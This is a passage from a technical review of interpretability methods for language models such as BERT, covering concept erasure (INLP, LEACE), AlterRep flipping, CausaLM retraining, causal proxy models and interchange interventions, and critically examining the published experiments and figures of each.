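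The choice of erasure method can also change where a concept seems to matter. *LEACE* reports a test on BERT in which INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE did the most at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had found the largest effect at layer 11 using INLP, but they had subtracted the effect of random removal, which probably filtered out much of the general damage. When words were masked, they found the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12, so even a good erasure method's results apply only to the kind of input tested.

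### Concepts that go together

Even careful erasure of one concept can remove information about another if the two are correlated. Suppose the first number in a two-dimensional representation stands for a person's profession and the second for gender. A fair classifier uses only the first number and predicts "surgeon" when it is positive. Ideally, a gender probe would have the weights (0, 1), but it may learn (0.6, 0.8) if more of the surgeons in the data are of one gender.

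With the weights from the earlier example, the attempted erasure moves two surgeons of different genders from (1, 3) and (1, −3) to (−0.8, 0.6) and (2.08, −1.56). The classifier, which ignored gender before the erasure, now rejects the first surgeon and accepts the second.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a gender probe can rely on profession even when gender features alone would give it 100% accuracy. The proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If profession also separates those nearest examples by gender, giving profession some weight in the probe widens the margin.

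They then tested INLP on classifiers trained to ignore a concept, using only data in which the concept never varied. One classifier had to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Erasing negation should not affect a classifier that ignores it. But INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction except zero. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone relying on these drops would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers used the concepts.

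Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used an artificial dataset in which they could edit the concept directly. When accuracy had only begun to drop, changing the concept shifted the classifier's predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

Removing random directions is a weak control here, because random directions don't correlate with the task as wrongly chosen ones do. Giving the model the removed property's labels is a better test. If removing gender also removed information about professions, gender labels couldn't restore it unless the two were very strongly correlated. Coarse part-of-speech labels restored BERT's accuracy completely. Elazar and colleagues note that unrelated information may still have been lost, since recovery shows only that the model can do the task with the label.

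Mean projection and LEACE have the same problem. If profession correlates with gender, the number that encodes profession has a different average for each gender, and making the averages equal has to change that number. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a later eraser called SPLINCE removes the concept linearly while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label. This protects the features a task needs, but researchers have to specify the task in advance.

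### What a linear eraser leaves behind

Suppose one number in a representation is −1 or 1, equally often, for nouns and 0 for all other words. The average is 0 in both groups, so by the theorem in *LEACE* there is nothing to erase, even though squaring the number separates nouns from other words perfectly. A neural network can easily learn to do something similar.

Elazar and colleagues treat BERT's output step as linear, so it can't use nonlinear traces of a concept that remain after erasure. But if the erasure happens in an earlier layer, later layers can use those traces. When the researchers erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with words visible, probes on later layers were only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than usual. Those layers may have rebuilt the concept from nonlinear traces, or from BERT's special marker tokens, which the researchers had left unchanged.

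A fall in performance is still informative in this situation and may understate the concept's importance, but an unchanged result is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that the model may hold the same information in several places or reach the answer by another route. Researchers met the same backup problem when they removed attention heads.

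*Shielded Representations* (2023) builds a nonlinear eraser by training a neural network to predict the concept and using its gradients to move each representation to a point where the network's prediction is uncertain. But a different network may still be able to predict the concept. *LEACE* cites earlier work in which erasers designed for one type of nonlinear classifier did not protect well against others. It conjectures that no general method can block every nonlinear classifier and keep the rest of the representation intact. More powerful erasers may also do more damage to the rest of the representation, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, so removing the last traces of a concept could make the result harder to interpret.

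### Flipping a concept instead of erasing it

Erasure also produces representations that correspond to no possible text. Every English noun is either singular or plural, for example, so a model may behave strangely when given the representation of a noun with its number erased. AlterRep avoids this by using the classifiers that INLP finds to change a concept to its other value (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*).

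INLP splits each representation into a part that predicts the concept and a part that doesn't. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 3) is the sum of (1.8, 2.4), which lies along w, and (−0.8, 0.6), which remains after erasure. AlterRep reverses the first part and multiplies it by a strength α:

(−0.8, 0.6) − α × (1.8, 2.4)

With α = 1, this gives (−2.6, −1.8), the mirror image across the boundary, with a score of −3 instead of 3. If a representation already has the desired value, AlterRep keeps the sign and only applies α.

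Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to study relative clauses in sentences such as "The skater the officers love [is/are] happy". The verb is outside the clause "the officers love" and must agree with "skater". If BERT uses the clause's boundaries to choose the verb form, then altering its representation to encode the verb as inside the clause should make it choose "are" more often, and encoding the verb more strongly as outside should make it choose "are" less often. Neither change should matter when both nouns have the same number, or when there is no relative clause. To avoid changing number by accident, the researchers trained the classifiers on past-tense sentences, whose verbs don't show number.

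Using eight directions and α = 4, they got the predicted increase in errors from the middle layers of BERT-base, peaking at 14 percentage points at layer 7. The opposite change lowered the error rate by at most 2 points, but the rate was only 8% to begin with. In sentences BERT had originally got wrong, the error rate fell by up to 16 points. Errors on the control sentences did not change significantly, and flipping random directions produced only small changes that didn't fit the predictions. Probes could find the clause boundaries in every layer, including those where flipping did not have the predicted effect.

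This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because damage is unlikely to raise errors when the representation is pushed one way, lower them when it is pushed the other way, and leave closely matched sentences unaffected. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well, which suggests that BERT represents the different types in a partly shared way. The method is still linear, so Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about negative results. A large α may also push a representation beyond anything the model normally produces, although they found similar trends with other values.

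### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Elazar and colleagues had proposed that an intervention should change all of the targeted information (completeness) and leave everything else alone (selectivity, which here means something different from the selectivity of a probe). Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, developed scores for both goals. They trained separate "validation" probes on BERT's ordinary representations, then applied them to the altered ones.

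Their test sentences were of the type "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the information to preserve was the number of the other noun, "keys". If P is the validation probe's output for the target and P* is the output it should have, then

completeness = 1 − d(P, P*) / d_max

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and d_max is its largest possible value. For a flip, P* gives the new value a probability of 1. For an erasure, it gives every value the same probability. Selectivity is calculated in the same way, by comparing the probe's output for the other noun before and after the intervention. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method that changes nothing can't get a good score by being perfectly selective.

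These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

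FGSM and PGD change a representation by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe, much as Giulianelli and colleagues had done with linear probes in an LSTM. FGSM and PGD were the more reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was better in the last three layers. RLACE finds a small set of directions to remove by training an eraser and a classifier against each other.

The contrast between INLP and AlterRep is striking because both used the same classifiers. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still assigned one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average, when it should have assigned each 50%. However, an eraser could get a low score even after removing all the information the probe could use, because the probe might still assign high probabilities to its predictions while being wrong half the time.

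Canby and colleagues offer a related explanation for INLP's low scores, which is that the probes were trained on singular and plural nouns but never on a noun without a number, so they may respond unpredictably to one. The rest of BERT was not trained on such nouns either, and this is their main argument against erasure in general. It is a good reason to prefer flipping where a concept has a natural opposite, but the low scores don't show how much of the concept INLP left behind. AlterRep's perfect completeness is also limited as evidence, because pushing a representation far past the boundary makes a probe more certain whether or not the result is realistic.

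They also answer earlier criticism of these methods, including that of Kumar and colleagues. They object that critics had tested only linear erasers, and had asked whether a model could be fine-tuned to use the concept afterwards instead of whether the model already used it. The first objection is fair. The second applies less well to the experiments with negation and tweets, because Kumar and colleagues kept the trained classifiers frozen during the erasure.

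*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) still uses these scores to compare a new flipping method with AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. The new method was usually the most reliable, though FGSM was more selective on one of the agreement tests.

### Side effects in generated text

Selectivity scores cover only the concepts a researcher chose to test. In their work on counterfactual text, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for side effects without choosing a concept first. They had GPT-2 XL and LLaMA3-8B continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens (words or parts of words). They altered the model and generated each continuation again with the same sampling noise. A perfectly selective intervention would have left nearly all of these sentences unchanged, since few of them were related to its target.

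They did not test INLP, but they tested a similar intervention, which shifted representations of one gender so that their average and spread matched those of the other. This changed completions unrelated to gender. Their most precise intervention was MEMIT, an editing method they used to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Even MEMIT changed unrelated text by 10–15%, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one version into the other.

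The edit changed more than the city in sentences about the Louvre itself. In one example, GPT-2 XL originally wrote that Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in Paris in 1308. After the edit, it wrote that Pope Hadrian founded the museum in Rome in 1108. Some of these changes may reasonably follow from the move, because a museum in Rome would have had a different founder. The percentages also exaggerate how much the model changed at any single step, because one different word early in a sentence can alter every word after it.

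## Retraining a model to forget a concept: CausaLM

CausaLM trains a second copy of BERT to produce representations without a given concept, whereas INLP and its successors remove the concept from representations that a trained network has computed. A researcher builds one classifier on the ordinary copy and another on the retrained one, gives both the same texts, and takes the difference between their predictions as the effect of the concept. The method doesn't require rewriting any text, so it can in principle handle topics and other concepts that are spread across a whole document.

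### The causal graph and the training

Feder and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their example of political news, arrows lead from the politician and the adjectives to the text, and a dashed line between the politician and the adjectives marks a possible common cause. Researchers use the graph to decide what the new encoder should forget and what it should keep. It should forget the treated concept, here the adjectives, whose effect they want to measure. It should keep a control concept, here the politician, that correlates with the treated concept.

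The procedure has four parts, and the first three run at the same time:

1. Continue BERT's training on its two original exercises, filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another.
2. Attach a small classifier that predicts the control concept, and train BERT to help it.
3. Attach another small classifier that predicts the treated concept, and train BERT to make it fail.
4. Train one classifier for the actual task on the original BERT and another on the new version, called BERT-CF (for "counterfactual").

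BERT's weights change so as to reduce the loss

L = L_words + L_next + L_control − λ L_treated

where each term is the error on one exercise. The minus sign rewards BERT for a large error on the treated concept, and λ, which was 1 in these experiments, sets the strength of the reward. The small classifier for that concept is still trying to reduce its own error, so the two compete. In practice a gradient reversal layer sits between them. It passes representations forward unchanged, but multiplies the training signal that comes back by −λ, so BERT learns the opposite of what would help the classifier.

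The exercise for the treated concept has to suit that concept. For gender, the small classifier predicts the gender of the person in the sentence. For adjectives, Feder and colleagues hid all the adjectives and an equal number of other words, and had the classifier guess which gaps had held adjectives. As a control, they had BERT label the part of speech of every non-adjective. A model that hides which gaps held adjectives may still use what "lovely" means, so this version depends more than the others on the forgetting spreading beyond the exercise.

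The estimator is called TReATE, for textual representation-based average treatment effect. If φ is the original encoder, φ_CF the forgetful one, f and f′ the classifiers trained on them, and z the list of probabilities that a classifier gives to the possible labels, then over n test texts

TReATE = (1/n) Σ ‖ z(f(φ(x))) − z(f′(φ_CF(x))) ‖

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If one classifier gives three labels the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect on that text is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The largest possible value is 2. The measure shows how far the predictions move but not in which direction, so differences on separate texts can't cancel out.

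### Texts with known effects

To check the estimates, Feder and colleagues needed pairs of texts that differed only in the treated concept. When the concept was adjectives, they took film and product reviews and deleted every word an automatic tagger had marked as an adjective, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". They concede that this sometimes breaks the grammar.

For gender and race, CausaLM expanded the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of template sentences that Kiritchenko and Mohammad published in 2018 to test for bias. The original sentences were so short that a classifier could memorise which emotion words went with which label. The expanded version, the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC), has 33,738 sentences from 42 templates instead of 11, with a median length of 14 words instead of 6. It adds places, relatives, times of day and emotion words that fit more than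 one mood. The classifier has to assign each sentence one of five moods. For "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the gender counterpart is "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym", and the race counterpart replaces Sara with Nia.

Each dataset came in three versions, balanced, gentle and aggressive, with increasing correlation between the concept and the correct label. For gender, the correlations were 0.001, 0.074 and 0.245. For adjectives, the researchers created the correlation by deleting negative reviews with many adjectives. In the aggressive version, they also deleted positive reviews with few adjectives. They could then see whether the estimates rose as the classifier learned to rely on the concept.

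The true effect, or ground truth, is the average difference between the original classifier's predictions on the two texts of each pair, again measured as a sum of absolute differences.

### How close the estimates came

For adjectives in the balanced reviews, CausaLM estimated an effect of 0.385, and the true effect was 0.397. A correlational baseline, which compares the average predictions for texts with and without the concept, gave 0.01. The results on the template sentences were:

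| Concept and version | True effect | CausaLM | Correlational baseline | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender, gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race, gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

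CausaLM's errors on these sentences are all below 0.04 and average 0.025, which is small on a scale that runs to 2. CausaLM clearly separates the one very large race effect from the two small ones. The same errors matter more for small effects. The estimate for balanced race is 3.3 times the true effect, and the estimates for balanced gender and gentle race are almost 1.5 times the true effects. Between the balanced and gentle versions, the true effect of race roughly doubled while the estimate fell slightly, so someone using CausaLM to audit a classifier would have missed the change.

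Five of the six estimates are too high, and in all five cases the published confidence intervals for the estimate and the true effect don't overlap. The intervals reflect variation between test sentences, so chance in the choice of sentences is unlikely to explain these errors.

In the balanced version, the true effect of gender was six times that of race, although neither concept was correlated with the labels. Feder and colleagues conclude that BERT already contained gender information that affects later decisions. That is plausible, but the gender edit is also larger, since it changes pronouns as well as the name, while the race edit changes only the name.

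### What the baselines were measuring

Confounding can't be the main reason the correlational baseline looks much worse than CausaLM in the balanced gender data. Names were assigned at random there, so sentences about men and women should otherwise be alike on average, and simply comparing the two groups should give the right answer.

A more likely reason is that the baseline averages the predictions for each group before taking the absolute difference, whereas CausaLM and the ground truth take the absolute difference for each text and then average. Suppose that changing the name raises the probability of anger by 0.04 in half of the sentences and lowers it by 0.04 in the other half. The baseline would show no effect, while the other two measures would show an effect of 0.04. Neither result is wrong, but they measure different things, so the gap between 0.02 and 0.086 is weak evidence about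 the value of causal methods.

One baseline figure also looks like a misprint. For balanced race, the paper gives 0.08 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.014, but the upper bound can't be lower than the lower bound. A value of 0.008 with an interval from 0.002 to 0.014 would be consistent, and would put the baseline closer to the true effect than CausaLM's estimate.

INLP overestimated every effect, including that of balanced race by a factor of 42. Feder and colleagues attribute such errors to its lack of control concepts. CausaLM uses these controls to protect features that merely correlate with race, so the comparison between the two methods was uneven.

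Missing controls probably explain only part of the error. Race correlated with almost nothing in the balanced version, so there was little for a control to protect. INLP's estimate also barely responded to the bias, rising by 0.059 when the true effect of race rose by 0.331. This suggests that most of the estimate came from something that stayed the same across the versions.

One candidate is the change of classifier. The ordinary classifier was a neural layer that used BERT's representations of all the words. INLP needs a single vector, so the researchers gave it only the vector for BERT's special marker at the start of the text, and followed it with logistic regression, a simpler linear classifier. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from this change. Using logistic regression on the same vector before and after the erasure would have been a fairer test of INLP.

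### Checks where no true effect is known

Topics were the hardest case because no simple edit changes a review's topic, so there was no ground truth. Feder and colleagues used a statistical topic model to sort the words in reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and films into 50 topics. They retrained BERT to forget the topic most typical of films while remembering the second most typical, and did the same for books.

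They expected the estimated effect to be largest in the topic's own domain, and it was. In the balanced version, the effect of the film topic was 0.207 on film reviews, 0.147 on kitchen reviews and 0.140 on electronics reviews. In the aggressive version, it was 0.605 on film reviews and about 0.27 on the other two. Adding a second control topic changed the film results only slightly, from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced version and from 0.605 to 0.607 in the aggressive one. If the first control had missed a lot of confounding, the second would probably have reduced the estimates more.

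The ranking of the domains is encouraging, but the sizes of the effects raise doubts. The film topic made up 28.1% of the average film review and 0.2% of the average kitchen review, so forgetting it should hardly change the predictions for kitchen reviews. Yet its balanced effect on kitchen reviews was 71% of its effect on film reviews. The topic's ten most typical words include "bad", so the forgetting may have removed some sentiment along with the subject. Any retraining of the encoder might also have moved the predictions by a similar amount.

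Other checks test the encoder directly, without counterfactual texts. New classifiers trained on BERT-CF were much worse at predicting the treated concept than those trained on the original BERT. They predicted gender only slightly better than chance, but BERT-CF retained more information about race and topics. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by only 2 to 10 percentage points. Feder and colleagues could check only the control concepts they had thought of, and they note that the forgetting may have damaged others.

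Training a new classifier is essential because the accuracy of the small classifier that BERT is trained against is a poor measure of whether BERT has forgotten the concept. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, using an LSTM trained to classify the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race, which they inferred from dialect. The classifier it was trained against ended up at 49.0% accuracy, no better than guessing. When they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data, it reached 56.0%, and on tweets the encoder had never seen, it reached 59.7%. Without any attempt at forgetting, the figure was 64.5%.

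In a task about whether tweets mentioned other users, the forgetting had even less effect on the writer's gender, reducing the accuracy of predicting it from 60.1% to 58.5%. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger competitors, heavier penalties and several competitors at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. Apparently, an encoder can learn to store the information in a form that its current competitor doesn't detect but a newly trained one can.

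Kumar and colleagues found a worse problem with the same technique, which failed to fully remove an unwanted concept from a classifier that relied on it and could make a classifier that had not used the concept start using it. They prove that a representation containing the concept may work better for the main task than one without it, even when a probe does equally well on both. A falling probe score therefore does not guarantee that training is moving towards the right representation.

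Feder and colleagues partly answer such results. In the earlier work, the encoder usually learned to forget a concept while learning the task, so the two aims could conflict. CausaLM avoids this by completing the forgetting before the task classifier is trained. But during the forgetting, BERT is still trained to predict missing words, which conflicts with forgetting gender because it needs gender to choose between "he" and "she".

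### Two classifiers instead of one

The ground truth compares one classifier's outputs on two texts, whereas TReATE compares two classifiers' outputs on the same text. Even if BERT-CF had forgotten nothing, the extra training would have slightly changed its representations, and therefore the probabilities from the classifier built on it. Because the estimator adds up absolute differences, these random differences can't cancel out. They tend to keep the estimate from falling below a certain level, which would explain why the small effects were overestimated.

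The obvious control is a third encoder that receives the extra training without the forgetting. Feder and colleagues trained one, called BERT-MLM, and defined a version of TReATE that compares it with the original BERT, but they report no values for this comparison. A value near 0.03 on the balanced race data would mean that the extra training accounts for almost all of the excess, while a value near zero would mean that the forgetting itself did unintended damage. Each experiment also seems to have used a single random seed, so there is no measure of how much the estimates vary between training runs.

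The published figures still limit how large the random disagreement between classifiers could be. For balanced race, the two classifiers differed by only 0.046 in total, so random disagreement in that run can't have been larger. It is therefore probably small on template sentences, and an estimate of 0.332 must mostly reflect something else. It may be larger on full reviews, as the film topic's effect on kitchen reviews suggests. If retraining contributed a comparable amount to the adjective estimate, the near-perfect match with the true effect was partly luck.

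BERT-MLM does appear in another experiment, and there it strengthens the case for CausaLM. Classifiers trained on the aggressive data, where the concept was a tempting shortcut, were tested on balanced data, where it no longer helped:

| Concept | Original BERT | Extra training only | Extra training with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 75.0% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Topics | 58.4% | 56.4% | 74.2% |
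| Gender | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Race | 92.2% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

Extra training alone did not help, so the improvement came from forgetting the concept. The classifiers built on BERT-CF evidently relied less on the shortcut. This is good evidence that the intervention changed what it was meant to change, but it doesn't show that TReATE measures the size of the change correctly.

### Erasing a concept and swapping it

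The estimate and the ground truth both describe removal for adjectives, but not for gender and race. The paired sentences for gender replace a woman with a man, while BERT-CF is supposed to represent a person of no particular gender. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because their framework can remove a concept but cannot change its value.

Erasing a concept and swapping it can have effects of different sizes, even if both are done perfectly. Suppose a classifier gives joy a probability of 0.60 when a sentence is about a woman and 0.50 when it is about a man, and a gender-blind classifier gives 0.55 to both. Swapping the gender changes the probability by 0.10, but erasing it changes the probability by only 0.05. More generally, if the blind classifier treats both sentences alike, the average effect of erasure over the pair is at least half the effect of the swap.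 It is exactly half when the blind classifier's probabilities lie between the original classifier's probabilities for the two sentences, and larger otherwise.

By this reasoning, a perfect erasure of gender in the balanced data could have given an estimate as low as 0.043, but CausaLM gave 0.125. The theory therefore doesn't predict the agreement between estimates and swap effects in the table, and this agreement may not carry over to other data. It could also result from two errors that offset each other, with erasure making the estimates too small and retraining making them larger.

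### Whether a retrained model can explain the original

A more basic objection is that TReATE describes a different model from the one it is meant to explain. A classifier trained on BERT-CF never had access to the concept, so it learned to classify without it. If the original classifier relies on adjectives to judge reviews, its replacement may learn to make the same predictions from phrases such as "sent it back". TReATE would then be close to zero, although deleting the adjectives would make the original much less accurate. Li and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2016, when networks retrained without their most important input dimensions performed just as well as before.

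CausaLM depends on the assumption that comparing a text's original representation with its counterfactual one is a good approximation to comparing the text with a properly rewritten version. Feder and colleagues state this assumption openly and relate it to Pearl's idea of process control, in which someone who can't set a variable directly intervenes on the process it feeds into, which here is the encoder. Their main evidence for the assumption is that CausaLM's estimates match the ground truth.

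That evidence counts against the extreme form of the objection, that the second classifier fully compensates for the missing concept. If it had, the estimates for adjectives and for race in the aggressive data would have been far too low, and they were not. Retraining also avoids amnesic probing's problem with unfamiliar representations, because the classifier on BERT-CF was trained on BERT-CF's representations. But compensation could be stronger in data with more alternative cues than template sentences have, and researchers can't tell from TReATE alone when it occurs.

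The estimate also depends on the causal graph. Feder and colleagues discuss hospital notes in which a patient's depression influences the doctor's recommendation, and the recommendation shapes the text. Retraining can't make an encoder forget the depression and keep everything about the recommendation, because depression partly determines the recommendation. The estimate would then combine the direct effect of depression with its indirect effect through the recommendation. If depression were the recommendation's only cause, there would be no way to separate their effects. Feder and colleagues rightly argue that methods without an explicit graph also make assumptions, only less visibly, but this doesn't help a researcher who is unsure which graph to draw.

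### Later methods that keep the original model in view

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, avoid both the retraining and the mismatch between erasing and swapping. They split each of BERT's representations into a part x∥ that linearly predicts the concept and a remainder x⊥ that doesn't, much as AlterRep does. They then replace the first part with the value one would expect, given the remainder, in a text with the other concept value z:

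x∥ → W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

Linear regression on texts that actually have the value z gives W and b. The same classifier is used on the old and new representations, so separate training runs can't add noise. The method also handles concepts with more than two values.

They tested this on EEEC+, a larger corpus with 40,000 sentences in each version and three racial groups. Their effects are half the sum of absolute differences, so the scale runs to 1:

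| Concept and version | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.192 | 0.211 |

The estimates are reasonable for biased classifiers, but in the balanced data they are only about a tenth of the true effects, which CausaLM overestimated. Lemberger and Saillenfest consider a value near zero correct for an unbiased classifier. If they are right, the large "true" effects may come from sensitivity to particular names and other details of wording, which the regression averages out. Paired sentences would then be an imperfect standard for small effects.

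CausaLM also reports a strong correlation between estimated and true effects on individual sentences in the aggressive data, above 0.75 for 66% of the observations in the gender experiment. But the researchers chose these observations by how closely the predictions for the artificial representation matched those for the real counterpart. When the two sets of predictions agree, the estimated and true effects must also agree, so the selection guarantees much of the correlation. Without counterfactual texts, a researcher couldn't tell which sentences belong to the reliable group.

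Changing a concept's value rather than erasing it lets researchers ask more specific questions. Lemberger and Saillenfest applied the method to a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. The classifier labelled some male interior designers correctly once their representations were switched to female. It had previously labelled 38% of these men as architects. An average effect of gender across all occupations would not have shown this.

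Causal proxy models also use a second network, as CausaLM does, but train it for a different purpose. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) start with a copy, P, of the classifier they want to explain, N, and train P on two tasks. Given an ordinary text x, P must produce the same output as N. Given x with an added instruction, such as "set food to negative", P must produce the output that N gives for a version of x that describes the food as bad. After training, P can predict how N would respond to the change without seeing the changed text.

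The instruction can be a special token at the end of the text. In another version, the researchers insert part of the representation of a different review that has the desired value, which forces P to store each concept in a known place. In both versions, P can do more than remove information, and it is trained to match the behaviour of the original model. If a change would cause N to make an error, P has to learn to make the same error, which directly addresses the objection about compensation.

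The drawback is that someone has to supply counterfactual texts for training, a requirement CausaLM was designed to avoid. Wu and colleagues used 19,684 pairs based on human edits of restaurant reviews. They also tried 74,574 pairs made by matching each review with another existing one that had the desired value for one concept and the same values for the rest. The human edits gave better explanations, but matching reviews takes much less work where the concepts have already been labelled.

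Wu and colleagues also suggest using the proxy in place of the original model. With BERT and human-edited pairs, the version of the proxy that stores concepts in known places scored 0.69 on the rating task, compared with 0.70 for the original classifier, on a measure that combines precision and recall. If the proxy replaces the original, its explanations only have to account for its own predictions, and they did this somewhat better than they accounted for the original's. BERT-CF could not replace the original because it is trained to forget the concept whose influence it is meant to reveal.

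## Swapping representations between inputs to test for an algorithm

Erasing a concept, or retraining a model to forget it, can show whether the model uses the concept, but not how. To study how, researchers write down an algorithm the network might be following and test whether a representation behaves like one of the algorithm's steps. They do this with an interchange intervention, which replaces a representation computed on one input with the representation computed at the same place in the network on another input.

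### An adding machine

In 2021, Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts explained the method with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm first computes a partial sum S = x + y, then adds z. A researcher who suspects that certain neurons hold S can check as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), where S is 9.
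3. Return to the base input, but set S to 9. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same with the network. Record the suspected neurons on (4, 5, 6), insert their values into a run on (1, 2, 3), and see whether the output is 12.

Researchers who measure indirect effects also swap representations, but they measure how much the output changes. In a test for an algorithm, the algorithm determines in advance what the new output should be.

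A single swap is weak evidence that the neurons hold x + y. In this example, neurons that held y + z would also give 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the output would be 12 if the neurons held x + y and 13 if they held y + z. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs.

If the network and the algorithm agree on every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Let A be the algorithm, V its intermediate variable, N the network and L the location of the suspected representation. For every base input b and source input s, it must be true that

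A(b, with V set to V(s)) = N(b, with L set to L(s))

If b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the equation only requires the network to give the algorithm's answer. An ordinary accuracy test covers only these cases. The other pairs test how the network arrives at its answers. For algorithms with several intermediate variables, the strict definition assigns each variable its own part of the network and also covers interventions on several variables at once.

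### Word entailment and negation

The first study of this kind, published a year before the adder study, was *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which examined how BERT handles negation. They wrote 2,678 sentence pairs that differed in one word, which was more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the inference, so if the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. "Not" appeared in 1,202 pairs, and the correct label was always "entailment" or "neutral".

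A two-step algorithm solves the task perfectly. It works out which of the two words is more general, then reverses that relation if the sentences contain "not".

BERT did not follow this algorithm after training on a standard inference dataset. It labelled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" correctly but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was evidently ignoring the negation. Geiger and colleagues then trained it further on some of the negated pairs. Its accuracy rose to 90.0% on other negated pairs, whose key words had not appeared with "not" in that training.

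Geiger and colleagues looked for the word relation in the vectors for the two differing words and for BERT's special marker token at each of 12 layers, 36 locations in total. Probes predicted the relation well at all but two of these locations, so they did little to narrow the search. Testing every pair of examples at all 36 locations would have taken over 250 million swaps. Geiger and colleagues instead tested a random sample at each location and chose the most promising one, the second sentence's differing word at layer 3. They then tested every ordered pair there, which took about 7 million swaps.

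In one illustration, the base pair contains "not" and goes from "trees" to "elms", so the correct label is "entailment". The source pair goes from "pugs" to "dogs", which is the opposite relation. If the vector for "elms" encodes the relation between the two words, replacing it with the vector for "dogs" should change the model's label to "neutral".

BERT did not match the algorithm on the whole dataset, so the researchers searched for subsets on which it did. They linked two examples if the swaps between them gave the algorithm's output, then looked for groups in which all examples were linked to each other. No practical method is guaranteed to find the largest group, so they used a simple search that repeatedly dropped the worst-connected example. This search found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. They concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment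 and negation".

### What agreement on a subset is worth

The four groups contain 245 examples, or 9% of the dataset, but the swaps within them make up only about 0.2% of the 7 million. Anyone who searches that many results will find some group without failures, so we need to know how large a group must be to be surprising.

Geiger and colleagues compared their groups with what would happen if every link were a coin flip. The expected number of groups of size k would then be

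C(2678, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2)

where the first factor counts the possible groups and the second is the probability that all the links in a group are present. For groups of more than 20 examples, this is below 10⁻⁸. The calculation counts every group the search could have found, so it does allow for choosing the subsets after the fact.

It also assumes that the links are independent, which is doubtful. The largest group contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (the more specific words), which means many of its examples resemble one another. But this similarity alone doesn't make the coin-flip explanation plausible. Even if each hyponym counted as a single unit, the expected number of matching groups of 13 out of 69 would be about 10⁻¹⁰.

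The comparison is weak because a trained network that solves the task in some other way would not behave like a series of coin flips. For example, if swaps at the chosen location never changed BERT's answer, all 1,339 examples with the same word relation could form one group. Geiger and colleagues ruled this out by requiring swaps that changed the output, but two other explanations are harder to exclude.

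One alternative explanation is that the inserted vector carries the source's final answer rather than the word relation. When both pairs contain "not", or neither does, the algorithm's output after the swap is the source's answer, so both explanations lead to the same expected output. Only swaps between a pair with "not" and a pair without it can distinguish the two explanations. The alternative is plausible because probes could also predict the final answer at this location.

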